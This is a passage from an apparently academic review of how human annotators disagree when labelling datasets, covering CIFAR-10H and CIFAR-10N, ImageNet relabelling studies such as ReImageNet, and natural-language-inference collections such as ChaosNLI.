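Other departures from the official labels are hardly mistakes. For photographs of a man holding a flatfish, the official label is "flatfish", but workers tended to choose "man". Both are in the picture, and the disagreement is about which one to label.

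Someone could make moral disagreement look ordinary by comparing it with CIFAR-100N, or exceptional by comparing it with CIFAR-10H. Either comparison is fair only if the moral study resembles the photograph study in quality control and number of options.

### What people disagreed about

Peterson and colleagues chose tiny photographs because people make few errors on sharp ones when the categories don't overlap, so a handful of responses reveals little. Battleday and colleagues likewise compare low resolution to removing information from the picture. Much of the disagreement in CIFAR-10H is therefore probably annotation error.

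Sharper pictures might not remove all of the disagreement. Peterson and colleagues also liked CIFAR-10 because it includes photographs near the boundaries between categories, which more carefully curated collections leave out. Some vehicles may be hard to classify as automobiles or trucks at any resolution. One could measure the effect of resolution by showing the same workers the sharp originals and counting how many changed their answers. The disagreement that remained would be a better baseline for moral dilemmas, where annotators can usually read the whole story.

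Collins and colleagues point out that a photograph would look unanimous if every annotator were 51 percent sure of one label and 49 percent sure of another, because clicks don't record doubt. For their dataset, CIFAR-10S, they asked 248 people for probabilities instead. Each person named the most likely label and could add a second, gave a probability for each, and marked any labels that were definitely wrong. The study covered 1,000 photographs, most of them among the most divisive in CIFAR-10H, with about six people per photograph. Even on these, the label people rated most likely matched the official one about 84 percent of the time, slightly more often than CIFAR-10N workers' labels did on ordinary photographs.

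The entropies of the CIFAR-10S and CIFAR-10H labels had a correlation of 0.60, and the CIFAR-10S labels gave the top category less probability when the earlier workers had disagreed about the photograph. So individuals tend to be unsure about the photographs that people disagree on. But Collins and colleagues asked participants to consider how 100 other workers would respond, so some of the stated probabilities may be predictions of disagreement more than reports of doubt.

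Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, recorded doubt more directly. They showed 480 people images of handwritten digits and computer-made blends of two digits, and asked them to answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each digit from 0 to 9. On average, 14 percent of annotators expressed some doubt about a handwritten digit and 42 percent about a blend. There was some disagreement on 40 percent of the handwritten digits and 81 percent of the blends.

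If people disagree because information is missing, one would expect them to feel unsure as well. A moral dilemma could divide people just as evenly while each felt certain, and a dataset that records only one click per person on each item would not distinguish the two cases.

### What machines learn from conflicting labels

The first premise of the baseline argument was that machines learn categories well from labels on which people disagree. Wei and colleagues tested this. A standard network trained on the official labels classified about 93 percent of new photographs correctly. The figure fell to 88 percent with majority labels and to 85 to 86 percent with one worker's label per photograph. DivideMix, a method that picks out labels likely to be wrong and treats those photographs as unlabelled, reached 95.2 percent with single workers' labels and 95.4 percent with the official ones.

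So a network can recover almost completely when one label in six is wrong. Recovery was less complete on CIFAR-100N, where DivideMix's accuracy fell from 77 percent with the official labels to 71 percent with the workers' labels. People's errors also lowered accuracy more than artificial ones. Wei and colleagues made a second version of each set of CIFAR-10N labels in which a program swapped labels at random, matching the workers' error rate for each pair of categories. The standard network scored 4 to 9 percentage points higher with these artificial errors than with the real ones. Real errors fall on confusing photographs, so a network can learn the mistake as part of the category.

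These results depend on each image having a correct label to recover. When a method like DivideMix discards labels that don't fit the general pattern, it improves the data if those labels are mistakes. On a moral dataset, it might discard the considered views of a minority, and without official labels, researchers couldn't detect the loss by measuring accuracy.

**Training on the whole distribution.** Peterson and colleagues instead kept the disagreement. They trained eight kinds of network on CIFAR-10H, once with the official labels and once with the label distributions. With the distributions, average accuracy on other CIFAR-10 photographs rose from 83.5 to 84.5 percent. On less familiar pictures, such as gazelles that the network should label as deer, it rose from 49.4 to 51.4 percent. Cross-entropy, a penalty that is largest when a network gives the right label a very low probability,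 fell by 29 percent on CIFAR-10 and 38 percent on the unfamiliar pictures. The networks also became much less confident when they were wrong, but only slightly less confident when they were right.

Peterson and colleagues then tested whether any softened labels would work as well. In one test, they gave every photograph in a category that category's average distribution. For one typical network, cross-entropy against people's labels was 0.59 after further training on official labels, 0.39 with the category averages and 0.32 with each photograph's own distribution. The network had learned something from the differences between photographs in the same category, such as which cats look like dogs, so the disagreement can't have been mere noise.

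Training on people's distributions also made five of the eight networks more accurate on images whose pixels had been slightly changed to mislead them. Those five were still right only 8 to 35 percent of the time on these images.

Pavlovic and colleagues point out that in the 2019 comparison, new annotators sometimes outvote a wrong official label, so a network trained on their distributions gets corrected labels as well as information about doubt. To separate the two, the researchers also trained networks on the new majority labels alone. On handwritten digits that divided annotators, switching from the original labels to the new majority changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +1.7 percentage points. Switching from the majority to the full distribution then added 0.9 to 4.9 points. Corrections mattered more for the blended digits, whose original labels came from a program and often differed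 from what people saw. On blends that everyone labelled alike, corrections added 9 to 15 points.

The larger benefit was in matching people's uncertainty. On handwritten digits that divided annotators, the distance between the most accurate of the three networks' predictions and the annotators' distribution was 2.21 after training on the original labels, 1.66 after training on new majority labels and 0.67 after training on distributions. On digits that everyone labelled alike, all three figures were about 0.18. Pavlovic and colleagues caution that digits are a simple case and that the results may not carry over to natural photographs or language.

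*Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) makes a similar comparison on CIFAR-10H itself, with majority labels and distributions from the same annotators. Accuracy was 85.7 percent with majority labels and 86.9 percent with distributions, a difference about as large as the variation between runs. Using distributions reduced the calibration error, which is the average gap between a network's confidence and how often it is right, from 7 percentage points to 2. Mixup, a technique that trains networks on blends of two photographs and their labels, gave the highest accuracy at 88.2 percent, but its calibration error was 10 points. People's disagreement therefore adds little that other techniques can't supply if the aim is only to classify the photograph, but it helps much more if the network should also predict when people would be unsure.

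Sucholutsky, Battleday and colleagues (2022), in *On the Informativeness of Supervision Signals*, explain why the gains should depend on the amount of data. They treat a label as a set of comparisons. The label "dog" makes nine, because it places the picture closer to dogs than to each of the other nine categories. A distribution that ranks all ten categories makes 45. The extra comparisons matter most when there are few examples of each category, while a very large collection of single labels can make up for the difference. Most CIFAR-10H distributions provide fewer than 45 comparisons, because a photograph on which people used only two labels yields 17 and a unanimous one yields nine.

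Researchers may not need 51 people per photograph to get these benefits. Pavlovic and colleagues used about six. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh cut the CIFAR-10H labels to as few as five per photograph. They found that networks did better when trained on one of those votes at a time, redrawn on each pass through the data, than when trained on the rough distribution that five votes give. Collins and colleagues got similar results with six people's probabilities and 51 people's clicks. But their participants took about 32 seconds per photograph, against 1.8 seconds for a click, so six people took about 190 seconds in total, compared with 92 for 51 people clicking.

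## Relabelling ImageNet: errors, several right answers and arbitrary categories

The ten categories of CIFAR-10 hardly overlap, and its workers saw all ten names whenever they labelled a photograph. Neither is true of ImageNet, a much larger collection that researchers have used for over a decade to train and test image-recognition programs. The usual version has 1,000 categories, from snakes and dog breeds to laptops and barbershops, with more than a million pictures for training and another 50,000, 50 per category, for testing. Since 2020 several teams have relabelled some or all of these 50,000. They found plain mistakes, but also many pictures with more than one right label, and some for which no fact about the picture determines the label.

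### Search for a name, then ask people to confirm it

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, describe how ImageNet's makers produced the labels. They took category names from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and typed them into search engines. The search term became the label for each picture it found, before anyone had looked at the picture. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then saw the definition of one category, a link to Wikipedia and a grid of candidate pictures, and ticked each picture that contained an object in that category. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, explain that several people judged each picture and voting continued until confidence in the label passed a set threshold.

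Extra votes guard against careless workers, but they can't reveal a better label among the 999 other names that the workers never saw. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) shows a picture labelled "quill" that is really a feather boa, and a "passenger car" that is really a school bus. Each label looks plausible to someone who doesn't know that the better one was also on the list. Similarly, a worker looking at a desk with a screen and a keyboard on it would have confirmed the name of any of the three objects, so the label depended on which search had found the picture. Since ImageNet's makers kept only pictures that won a convincing majority, the collection looks more unanimous than its workers would have been if they had chosen freely from all the names.

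Tsipras and colleagues measured how much the form of the question matters. They took ten pictures from each category and gathered about 14 candidate labels per picture from the original label and the top five predictions of each of ten programs. Workers first saw one label at a time and answered the original question, whether the picture contained that thing. For nearly 40 percent of the pictures, they confirmed another label at least as often as the original one. They sometimes accepted as many as ten labels for a picture in which they saw only one object. New workers then saw the most popular candidates side by side and had to pick one label per object. They chose far fewer labels.

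### ReImageNet

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 pictures from scratch in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* and named the result ReImageNet. They found that about 12 percent of the original labels were wrong, 33.3 percent of the pictures had several valid labels, and 3.8 percent showed nothing from any of the 1,000 categories.

These groups overlap. The team counted 6,036 pictures whose original label was wrong. Of these, 1,886 showed nothing from any category, 2,763 had one right label that was not the original, and 1,387 had several right labels that did not include it. The original label was the only right answer for 28,685 pictures, or 57 percent, and for the rest it was either wrong or one of several right answers.

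Volkov and colleagues hired and trained seven annotators who were not experts in the subjects of the pictures. A thousand categories are too many to keep in mind, so the annotators worked through groups of related ones, typically about seven at a time. For each group, they first looked through the pictures and defined each category in a shared table. They then drew a box around each object that belonged to a category and labelled the box, while the screen showed a program's top 20 predictions as reminders. For animals and plants, they could consult iNaturalist, a website with expert-verified photographs. The shared table kept the annotators consistent, but Volkov and colleagues point out that a mistaken definition would have spread to every picture in its category.

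### Why the counts differ from study to study

Three teams relabelled ImageNet in 2020. Beyer and colleagues used six programs to propose labels and kept the original label whenever all six agreed with it, which left 24,889 pictures to re-examine. For each picture, five crowdworkers judged up to eight candidate labels. They answered "yes" if they were 95 percent sure that the object was there, "no" if they were 95 percent sure that it wasn't, and "maybe" otherwise. A statistical model combined the answers, giving more weight to raters it estimated to be reliable. For pictures of animals, the original label counted as a sixth rater because it often came from an expert website. In the end, 3,163 pictures had no label.

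Tsipras and colleagues had workers count the distinct objects in each of their 10,000 pictures, and 2,156 pictures had more than one. In 650 of those, most workers thought the main object was something other than what the ImageNet label named. For example, a picture might be labelled "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, when its most prominent object is a military uniform.

For *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020), Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues did the labelling themselves. Three of them spent three months reviewing every label that was the top prediction of any of 72 programs for 20,000 ImageNet pictures and about as many from a replication of ImageNet. The team wrote a 400-page guide to distinguishing the categories and consulted a dog-show judge with 20 years' experience about the hardest of the 118 dog breeds. They found that 18.2 percent of the ImageNet pictures had more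 than one right label.

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels and had Mechanical Turk workers check them. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, cite the resulting error rate as 5.83 percent, or about 2,900 of the 50,000 pictures. The workers checked only 5,440 pictures, so the algorithm may have missed some errors. However, the total seems to include about 600 pictures whose original label was right but not the only right one.

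Volkov and colleagues list how many pictures fall into each group under each team's labels. Readers can calculate from these counts how often a team did not accept the original label, including cases where the team accepted no label at all.

| Study | Pictures examined | Who judged | Several valid labels | Original label not accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beyer and colleagues | 24,889, with the other 25,111 left as they were | Five crowd workers per picture | 14.9% of 50,000 | 15.4% of 50,000 |
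| Tsipras and colleagues | 10,000 | Crowd workers | 21.6% | 18.0% |
| Shankar and colleagues | 20,000 | Three trained researchers | 18.2% | 4.5% |
| Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller | 5,440 flagged as suspicious | Crowd workers | 11.0% | 42% |
| Volkov and colleagues | 50,000 | Seven trained annotators | 33.3% | 12.1% |

Estimates of the share of pictures with several valid labels range from 11.0 to 33.3 percent, although all the pictures come from the same set of 50,000. The estimates differ partly because they use different denominators. The 11.0 percent covers only the flagged pictures, while the 14.9 percent is a share of all 50,000, though the raters saw only half of them. About 30 percent of the pictures they saw had several labels, which is close to ReImageNet's figure.

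The teams also considered different candidate labels. Shankar and colleagues judged only labels that some program had ranked first, which could leave out minor objects. Volkov's annotators could label anything they noticed, and at first they tried to label everything. They found a minivan in a picture of a balloon and a sock in a picture of a fountain, both so small that people could recognise them only by zooming in and using the surroundings as clues. Volkov and colleagues attribute their high figure to this thoroughness. It also made the labels depend on how hard each annotator looked, so they later told annotators to label only what stands out on first viewing.

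Overlapping categories add to the confusion. ImageNet has a category "tusker", meaning an animal with visible tusks, as well as "African elephant". Shankar and colleagues counted both as right for a tusked elephant, while Tsipras and colleagues told workers to choose one label for each object.

The last column of the table varies just as much, and not all of it reflects error in ImageNet. Tsipras's untrained workers had to choose among some of ImageNet's 24 kinds of terrier. When they guessed wrong, the original label counted as rejected even if it was right. Shankar and colleagues, who had studied the breeds, considered the original dog labels high quality because many came from owners' descriptions. The gap between 18.0 and 4.5 percent is therefore probably due in part to the new annotators' lack of expertise.

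Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, compared the earlier relabelling efforts picture by picture. They found that 57.2 percent of the pictures had been reviewed by more than one study, but only 33 percent of the whole set had received identical labels, so the studies differed on about four in ten of the pictures they shared. This test is strict, since two studies count as differing if one lists a keyboard and the other leaves it out. Where the studies agreed, the original label was right nearly 94 percent of the time. Kisel and colleagues attribute the differences to the teams interpreting the categories differently.

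None of these figures measures how often two individual labellers disagree. The 12 percent comes from comparing one trained team's conclusions with labels that a search engine had supplied and workers had merely confirmed. Comparing it with the rate at which two forum readers disagree about a quarrel would be misleading.

### What it took to settle a label

Some ImageNet labels are simple annotation errors that a second look is enough to catch. One picture labelled "pier" shows a suspension bridge. The category "tiger cat", which WordNet defines as a cat with a striped coat, contains many photographs of tigers. Kisel and colleagues ran a program that classified 23.8 percent of the category's training pictures as tigers, and they trust that figure as an estimate of the true share.

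Some labels depend on facts that only some people know. A picture labelled "Saharan horned viper" shows a sidewinder, a rattlesnake of the American deserts. The two species evolved separately to look almost the same, and non-experts can't tell them apart. Volkov and colleagues identified the snake through a reverse image search, which led them to a wildlife biologist in Utah who had taken the photograph. The original label was an annotation error, but looking more closely at the picture would not have exposed it.

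Luccioni and Rolnick (2023), in *Bugs in the Data*, recruited 20 wildlife experts to check the 13,450 pictures in all 269 categories of wild animals. The experts rejected 12.3 percent of the labels overall, with rates of 7 percent for birds and 27 percent for reptiles. The black-footed ferret is endangered and mostly nocturnal, and 48 of the 50 pictures in its category were wrong. Nearly all of those 48 showed pet ferrets indoors. The kit fox is a species, but a young fox of any species is also called a kit, and 92 percent of the pictures labelled "kit fox" showed cubs of other foxes. Ordinary workers had confirmed all of these labels by majority vote.

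The experts worked independently, and their answers had an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72. This is above the 0.67 that many language researchers ask for, but even people with graduate training in the animals concerned sometimes disagreed.

But hard-to-identify wildlife is not the main reason for ImageNet's errors. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier version of the ReImageNet labels that covered 625 categories and left out most of this wildlife. For 13.8 percent of those 31,250 pictures, the new labels did not include the original label. That is slightly higher than the rate at which the wildlife experts rejected labels.

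Some photographs have a right label that nobody can recover from the image. One in ImageNet shows a shore that could belong to a lake or to the sea. In two others, people have a white cream on their skin that might be sunscreen or body paint. Volkov and colleagues chose "sunscreen" for the one on a beach and "body paint" for the one at what looks like a festival, but admitted that they were guessing. An expert who relabelled the weasel family for Kisel and colleagues in 2024 found 30 percent of the "mink" pictures ambiguous because the animal was too far away or its distinguishing features weren't visible. Someone standing beside the photographer could have given the right answer in each case, but careful annotators who have only the picture may never agree, as with a blurred cat in CIFAR-10.

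**Several objects in view.** Shankar and colleagues show a wedding photograph with a bride and groom in front and a picket fence behind them. The original label is "picket fence". Suppose one annotator writes "gown" and another "picket fence". They have given different labels, but they don't disagree about anything, and each would accept the other's answer. The form made them differ by asking for a single label. The relabelling teams dealt with this by changing the form to allow any number of labels. (The verdict "everybody is wrong" does the same job on the Reddit forum when both sides have behaved badly.)

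They could have told annotators to name the main object instead, but people differ about which object that is. Volkov's annotators marked the objects they noticed immediately, and these weren't always the largest. They marked a small hockey puck but not a doormat that filled most of its picture.

ImageNet sometimes has two categories for the same kind of object. It separates "laptop" from "notebook computer", though WordNet defines both as small portable computers and adds only that a laptop can be used on one's lap. Learning more about a computer would not help an annotator choose between them. The program that Kisel and colleagues tested classified 36 percent of the "laptop" pictures as laptops and 45 percent as notebooks. ImageNet also separates "sunglass" from "sunglasses". WordNet defines a sunglass as a lens for starting fires with the sun's rays, but image searches for it returned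 sunglasses, so both categories contain pictures of sunglasses.

Here the teams stipulated an answer. Volkov and colleagues treat laptops and notebooks as equivalent, so either label is right. When one category lies wholly inside another, their annotators choose the more specific one, for example "bathtub" over "tub". Rules like these make results harder to compare with older ones, but people can follow them without giving up any belief about computers or bathtubs.

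**Questions that the category leaves open.** Annotators asked Volkov and colleagues whether a toy gun is a toy or a gun. They could see what the object was, and knowing more about guns would not have settled the question. The team decided that an imitation belongs to the category of the thing it imitates, and that annotators should mark it as a "rendition". The same rule covers drawings and sculptures. Without it, no photograph could count as a "triceratops". Another rule covers objects that appear only in a mirror. Vasudevan and colleagues took their paper's title from a picture of an unbaked bagel, which is labelled "dough" but which a program called "bagel". They thought that such reasonable answers should probably not count as mistakes.

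Experts run into the same difficulty. One of Luccioni and Rolnick's annotators wrote to them about the category "cricket". The annotator counts only one family of insects as crickets, which excludes katydids. But people in Britain call katydids "bush-crickets", and the annotator concluded that the right label depends on where one draws the boundary. The experts found 11.5 percent of the wildlife categories unclear in ways like this, and thought that 11.9 percent overlapped with another category. Scientific classification doesn't always help. Shankar and colleagues mention that entomologists still disagree about whether tiger beetles are a kind of ground beetle.

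The toy gun is a borderline case, because the ordinary meaning of "gun" doesn't clearly include or exclude it. "Weasel" is closer to a difference of standard. British speakers use the word for a few small species, while Americans may use it for the whole family, including minks and polecats. A British and an American annotator could know everything about an animal, have no doubt about how they use the word, and still label the animal differently. Kisel and colleagues propose settling this by stipulation too, with a narrow definition of the category.

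The argument against the baseline began from the claim that the animal in a photograph is a cat or a dog whatever annotators say. That is true of the bridge and the sidewinder, but annotators can have every relevant fact about the toy gun or the weasel and still need a rule to label it. Pictures like the last two seem to be a small part of the total. Among the 31,448 pictures with exactly one valid label, Volkov's annotators marked 410 (1.3 percent) as containing only renditions and 228 as containing only reflections. Pictures with several objects are far more common.

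### Rules that changed along the way

Volkov and colleagues had expected to write their guidelines in advance. They knew of ImageNet's problems from their earlier work and thought that trained annotators who stayed in touch with one another could settle any remaining questions. But new questions kept coming up in the group chat, and the team found more by secretly giving the same pictures to several annotators and comparing the results. Midway through, the team had to add the marks for renditions and reflections, change the rule on small objects and rewrite names and definitions. Annotators then began a second pass through pictures they had already labelled, using the finished rules.

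Some revisions changed the category to fit the pictures. In WordNet, "ear, spike, capitulum" means the head of a cereal plant, but nearly all of the category's pictures show corn, on the cob or in some other form. When a name didn't match the contents, Volkov and colleagues preferred to change the name and keep the pictures. Vasudevan and colleagues likewise used a category's pictures to decide what belonged in it, even when this went against their own understanding of the word.

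Choices like these affect the error rate. All 50 test pictures in the category "canoe" show kayaks, and ImageNet has no category for kayaks. All 50 labels are wrong under the current name, but renaming the category "kayak" would make them right without changing the pictures. When Kisel and colleagues gave a program the name "kayak" instead of "canoe", its accuracy on these pictures rose from 48 to 100 percent.

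The annotators also changed their minds about particular pictures. In the 2026 study of 625 categories, Kisel and colleagues selected pictures that the annotators and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, had labelled differently, and asked the annotators to look again. The annotators saw their own label, the original label, GPT-4o's and another program's, without being told which was which. In about half of these cases, they replaced their label with GPT-4o's or added GPT-4o's to it.

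That is half of the disputed pictures, not half of all pictures, and some annotators may have given in to a plausible suggestion. But they could not know that the suggestion came from a machine, and they rejected it in the other half of the cases. Many of their first labels must have been errors, even though they were trained, had no time limit and could ask colleagues for help.

Vasudevan and colleagues found something similar when five of them reviewed 676 supposed mistakes by one program. About 44 percent turned out to be right answers, unclear cases or pictures with a faulty label. Whenever the five disagreed about a new prediction, the minority explained their reasons before a final vote. Sometimes one person had noticed evidence that the other four had missed. In one case, the program had labelled a yellow car a taxi, although the car had no sign. The panel identified the city from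 a bridge in the background, looked up that city's taxis and found the same model with the same licence plate design.

### What programs learned from the original labels

By 2020, the best programs trained on ImageNet's faulty labels did better than the labels themselves. Beyer and colleagues compared programs with the original labels on pictures where the two disagreed and new labels supported only one of them. The original label was right in most of these cases for early programs, but the best programs of 2020 were right more often than the original label. Like the CIFAR-10N results, this supports the first premise of the baseline argument.

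The programs also learned which of several valid labels ImageNet was likely to use. A desktop computer usually appears with a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, all of which are ImageNet categories. A program that picked one of the valid labels at random would match the original label on about 30 percent of the "desktop computer" pictures. Two of the best programs matched it on 71 percent. Tsipras and colleagues also found that when most people named a different main object from the one ImageNet had labelled, programs still tended to predict the original label, presumably from cues that people don't consider important.

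ReImageNet shows the effect in newer systems. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, scored 72.5 percent against the original labels and 77.6 percent against the new ones. EVA-02, which was trained specifically on ImageNet, scored about 91 percent on both, even though the new labels allow several right answers. On pictures where the original label was wrong but another label was right, EVA-02 answered correctly only about a third of the time, and GPT-5.4 40 to 46 percent of the time.

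## Judging whether one sentence follows from another

What makes one sentence follow from another is less obvious than what makes an animal a cat. In formal logic, the second sentence follows if it is true in every possible situation in which the first is true. Very few of the inferences people make in everyday reading meet that standard. For example, if a woman on a bench is wearing headphones, it doesn't follow that she is listening to music, because she may have switched it off.

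Researchers therefore use a looser definition, which Pavlick and Kwiatkowski trace to a 2006 paper by Dagan and colleagues. A second sentence follows from a first if people who read the first would typically infer that the second is most likely true, given ordinary knowledge of language and the world. Some linguists objected that this leaves open how much outside knowledge an annotator may use. Christopher Manning, a language researcher, replied in 2006 that the task should feel natural to untrained people, because machines need to draw the inferences that people draw in practice. His view mostly prevailed, and the two best-known collections, SNLI (which starts from photo captions) and MNLI (which starts from letters, fiction, telephone calls and other texts), put natural judgements ahead of strict guidelines. But the definition doesn't specify how likely the second sentence must be for an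 annotator to say that it follows.

### One cluster of opinion or two

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski wanted to know whether disagreement about inferences is random error around a single right answer. They drew 100 sentence pairs from each of five datasets, with no sentence longer than 20 words, and showed each pair to 50 workers on Mechanical Turk. Workers moved a slider to show how likely the second sentence was, given the first. In the instructions' example, the first sentence describes a woman on a beach with her feet in the water. The slider belongs at the far right for the claim that she is outside, at the far left for the claim that she is in her living room, and in the middle for the claim that she has brown hair, because the first sentence doesn't include her hair color.

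The researchers dropped 14 workers whose ratings correlated poorly with everyone else's and 37 who gave too few usable ratings. This left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each. The researchers also rescaled each worker's ratings to the same average and spread, because some people use the whole slider and others stay near the middle.

For each pair, they then set ten ratings aside and fitted two models to the rest. The first was a single bell curve, whose centre stands for the true answer and whose width reflects how hard the pair is. The second was a mixture of one or more bell curves, each covering a share of the ratings. They compared the models by which gave the ten set-aside ratings a higher probability, because a model with more curves can nearly always match the ratings it was fitted to, even if the extra curves reflect only chance.

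One curve was enough for most pairs, and pairs rarely needed a third. But for 20 percent of pairs, a second curve covered more than a fifth of the ratings. When the mixture used extra curves, it generally predicted the unseen ratings better than a single curve did. In one pair, people disagreed about whether someone who confesses to something must have done it.

Random mistakes can't easily produce this pattern. They scatter ratings around the right answer, more widely for harder sentence pairs, but that doesn't make new people's ratings cluster around the same two values. Suppose half the workers put the slider near 0 and the other half near 40. The average is 20, a rating that hardly anyone gave, and collecting more ratings would only give a more precise estimate of that meaningless average.

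The test is less good at ruling out shared errors. If a third of the workers overlook the same word, their ratings also form a cluster. Ratings that pile up at one end of the slider and trail off towards the middle may also take two curves to fit, even if nobody holds a distinct second opinion. The 20 percent figure therefore shows that the disagreement has structure, but researchers would have to ask people for their reasons to find out what that structure is.

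### More information did not bring agreement

Perhaps people disagree because a short sentence leaves out the setting and they imagine different ones. If so, more context should help them agree, as a sharper photograph presumably would if they disagreed about a blurred picture of a cat.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski took sentences from Wikipedia and changed one word in each to a related word, such as its opposite or a more general term. Some raters saw only the two words, some saw the two sentences, and some read the whole original paragraph before judging the changed sentence. The variance of the ratings rose with the amount of context, from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. For example, raters who saw only the words "boating" and "picnicking" mostly agreed that one neither implies nor rules out the other. After reading a paragraph about boating on a particular canal,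 the larger group of raters thought the changed sentence was false, while a smaller group still thought it could be true or false.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski call the experiment exploratory because longer texts also demand more of the reader. Tired or hurried people give more erratic ratings, so variance could rise even if nobody's interpretation changed. Erratic ratings shouldn't form clusters, however, so the researchers also measured how much better the mixture predicted unseen ratings than the single curve did. This advantage was 0.11 for words, 0.21 for sentences and 0.22 for paragraphs, and the last two figures are too close to tell apart. Going from words to sentences therefore seems to have divided people into groups with different interpretations. The further rise in variance for paragraphs could be due to fatigue, but paragraphs didn't reduce the division either. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski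 suggest that most people share a default meaning for a bare word, whereas a paragraph gives them more to reason from, including what the writer meant.

*In the Eye of the Beholder* comes closer to the case of the sharper photograph. SNLI's first sentences are captions, so the researchers could show people the pictures instead. They chose 225 statements that SNLI's annotators had found undecided, and five people judged each statement from the caption and later from the picture. The majority label changed for 51 percent of the statements, but disagreement fell on only 63 statements and rose on 85. Pairwise disagreement, calculated from the published vote patterns, was 27 percent with captions and 31 percent with pictures. The study's own comparison, which uses entropy, found no clear difference.

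The annotators also rated their confidence from 1 to 6. With captions, average confidence was 5.4 when all five agreed and 4.7 when they split three to two, so people on both sides of a split were still fairly sure. People can therefore disagree confidently about what a caption or a snapshot implies, as well as about moral questions.

Annotators sometimes gave the same label both times but for different reasons. Two of the researchers compared the written explanations for the 170 statements on which the pattern of disagreement had changed, and found this in 157 of 850 cases.

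### A hundred labels for every pair

Thirty-nine ratings are enough to find a second cluster, but they measure its size only roughly. For ChaosNLI, Nie and colleagues collected 100 labels for each of 3,113 pairs from SNLI and MNLI. They chose pairs on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed, which make up about 15 percent of the sets they drew from. They screened out careless workers using only easy pairs with nearly unanimous answers, so no one was excluded for holding a minority view on a hard pair. About 40 percent of applicants failed the first test.

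The new majority differed from the old one for 25 percent of the SNLI pairs and 32 percent of the MNLI pairs. Assuming all the other labels in the two sets would have stood, those reversals make up 3.8 and 5.1 percent of the full sets. Some were lopsided. Three of the first five annotators thought the woman with the headphones was listening to music, but 93 of the new hundred chose "undecided". Nie and colleagues labelled their first option "definitely correct", which suggests a stricter standard than "most likely true" and may explain part of this shift. It doesn't explain reversals in the other direction. In one example, a man sees someone cocking a pair of pistols, and annotators judged whether he had seen that person preparing to fire. Three of the original five chose "undecided", but 94 of the new hundred said it followed.

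A vote of three to two is therefore weak evidence of what most people think, while a hundred votes are much stronger evidence. When Nie and colleagues asked a separate crowd of 100 people about 200 pairs from each source, its majority matched the first crowd's on 94 percent of the SNLI pairs and 86 percent of the MNLI pairs. The two crowds also divided over the labels in nearly the same proportions, with a Jensen–Shannon distance of 0.06 to 0.07 between their label distributions, where 0 would mean that they were identical.

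The language models of 2020 had not learned the human distribution of labels. Their best distances from it were 0.22 on SNLI and 0.31 on MNLI, where giving each label a probability of one third scored 0.30. They predicted the majority label about 90 percent of the time on the pairs with the most agreement, but only around 50 percent of the time on those with the least, which was sometimes worse than always guessing the most common label. Part of this drop is unavoidable, because when people split 51 to 49, which label gets the majority is largely chance.

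This qualifies the first premise of the baseline argument, that machines learn well from labels on which people disagree. The models learned well from sentence pairs on which people mostly agreed, but on pairs that divided people, they had not learned which label more people chose or what share chose it.

### What the disagreements are about

*Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (Jiang and de Marneffe, 2022) sorts the likely causes of disagreement on 450 of the MNLI pairs in ChaosNLI into ten categories. Some causes come from the meaning of the sentences, some from gaps in the guidelines and some from annotators' habits. The examples below are shortened, and the counts overlap because a pair can have more than one cause.

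| Where the cause lies | Cause | Example: first sentence, then second | Follows / undecided / false | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Likely but not certain | Someone calls a thing absurd and Sir James nods. Sir James thinks it absurd. | 63 / 35 / 2 | 165 |
| Meaning | What a word covers | Technological advances come in waves. Advances in electronics do. | 82 / 17 / 1 | 124 |
| Meaning | A hint that one can take back | A park got Corbett's name after independence. It used to have his name. | 36 / 34 / 30 | 24 |
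| Meaning | Typing errors and fragments | "profit rather". Our profit has not been good. | 3 / 90 / 7 | 22 |
| Meaning | Something taken for granted | What changed? Nothing changed. | 4 / 76 / 20 | 12 |
| Guidelines | Same person or event? | Nur Jahan's father was prime minister. Her husband was prime minister. | 24 / 45 / 31 | 75 |
| Guidelines | Questions, which are neither true nor false | Where is art? What is the place of virtue? | 1 / 59 / 40 | 15 |
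| Guidelines | At what time? | They cannot restrict a release after it is issued. They cannot restrict it. | 90 / 8 / 2 | 12 |
| Annotators | Letting a small addition pass | 58 percent of beds are empty. 58 percent are, said the report. | 97 / 3 / 0 | 51 |
| Annotators | Going by shared words | It sounds convincing when the townsfolk say it. They think it sounds convincing. | 68 / 27 / 5 | 8 |

The most common cause of disagreement is the loose definition. Annotators can all see that a nod usually signals agreement, but they differ over whether "usually" is enough for one sentence to follow from the other. This is a mild difference of standard, since a guideline could settle it. The second most common cause produces borderline cases. In another pair, the first sentence describes squeezing forty thousand people into what is probably a stadium, and the second says that it doesn't hold many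 people. The original annotators split three to two, and no fact about the building would settle how many people count as "many". Annotators who judge by the words the sentences share are probably making errors. Those who didn't take "said the report" into account may have missed it or thought it didn't matter.

Jiang and de Marneffe inferred these causes from the sentences, without asking the annotators. When they independently classified the same pairs, their alpha was 0.69, so they disagreed somewhat about why the annotators had disagreed.

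They also point out that similar votes can reflect either a shared uncertainty about the world or different readings of the text. The 63 votes on Sir James may come from people who all think that he probably agrees and who differ only in how likely a sentence must be before they say it follows. With Nur Jahan, readers who assume that both sentences refer to the same term of office can be certain that the second is false, because her father held the office then. Readers who think that her husband might have served at another time leave the question open.

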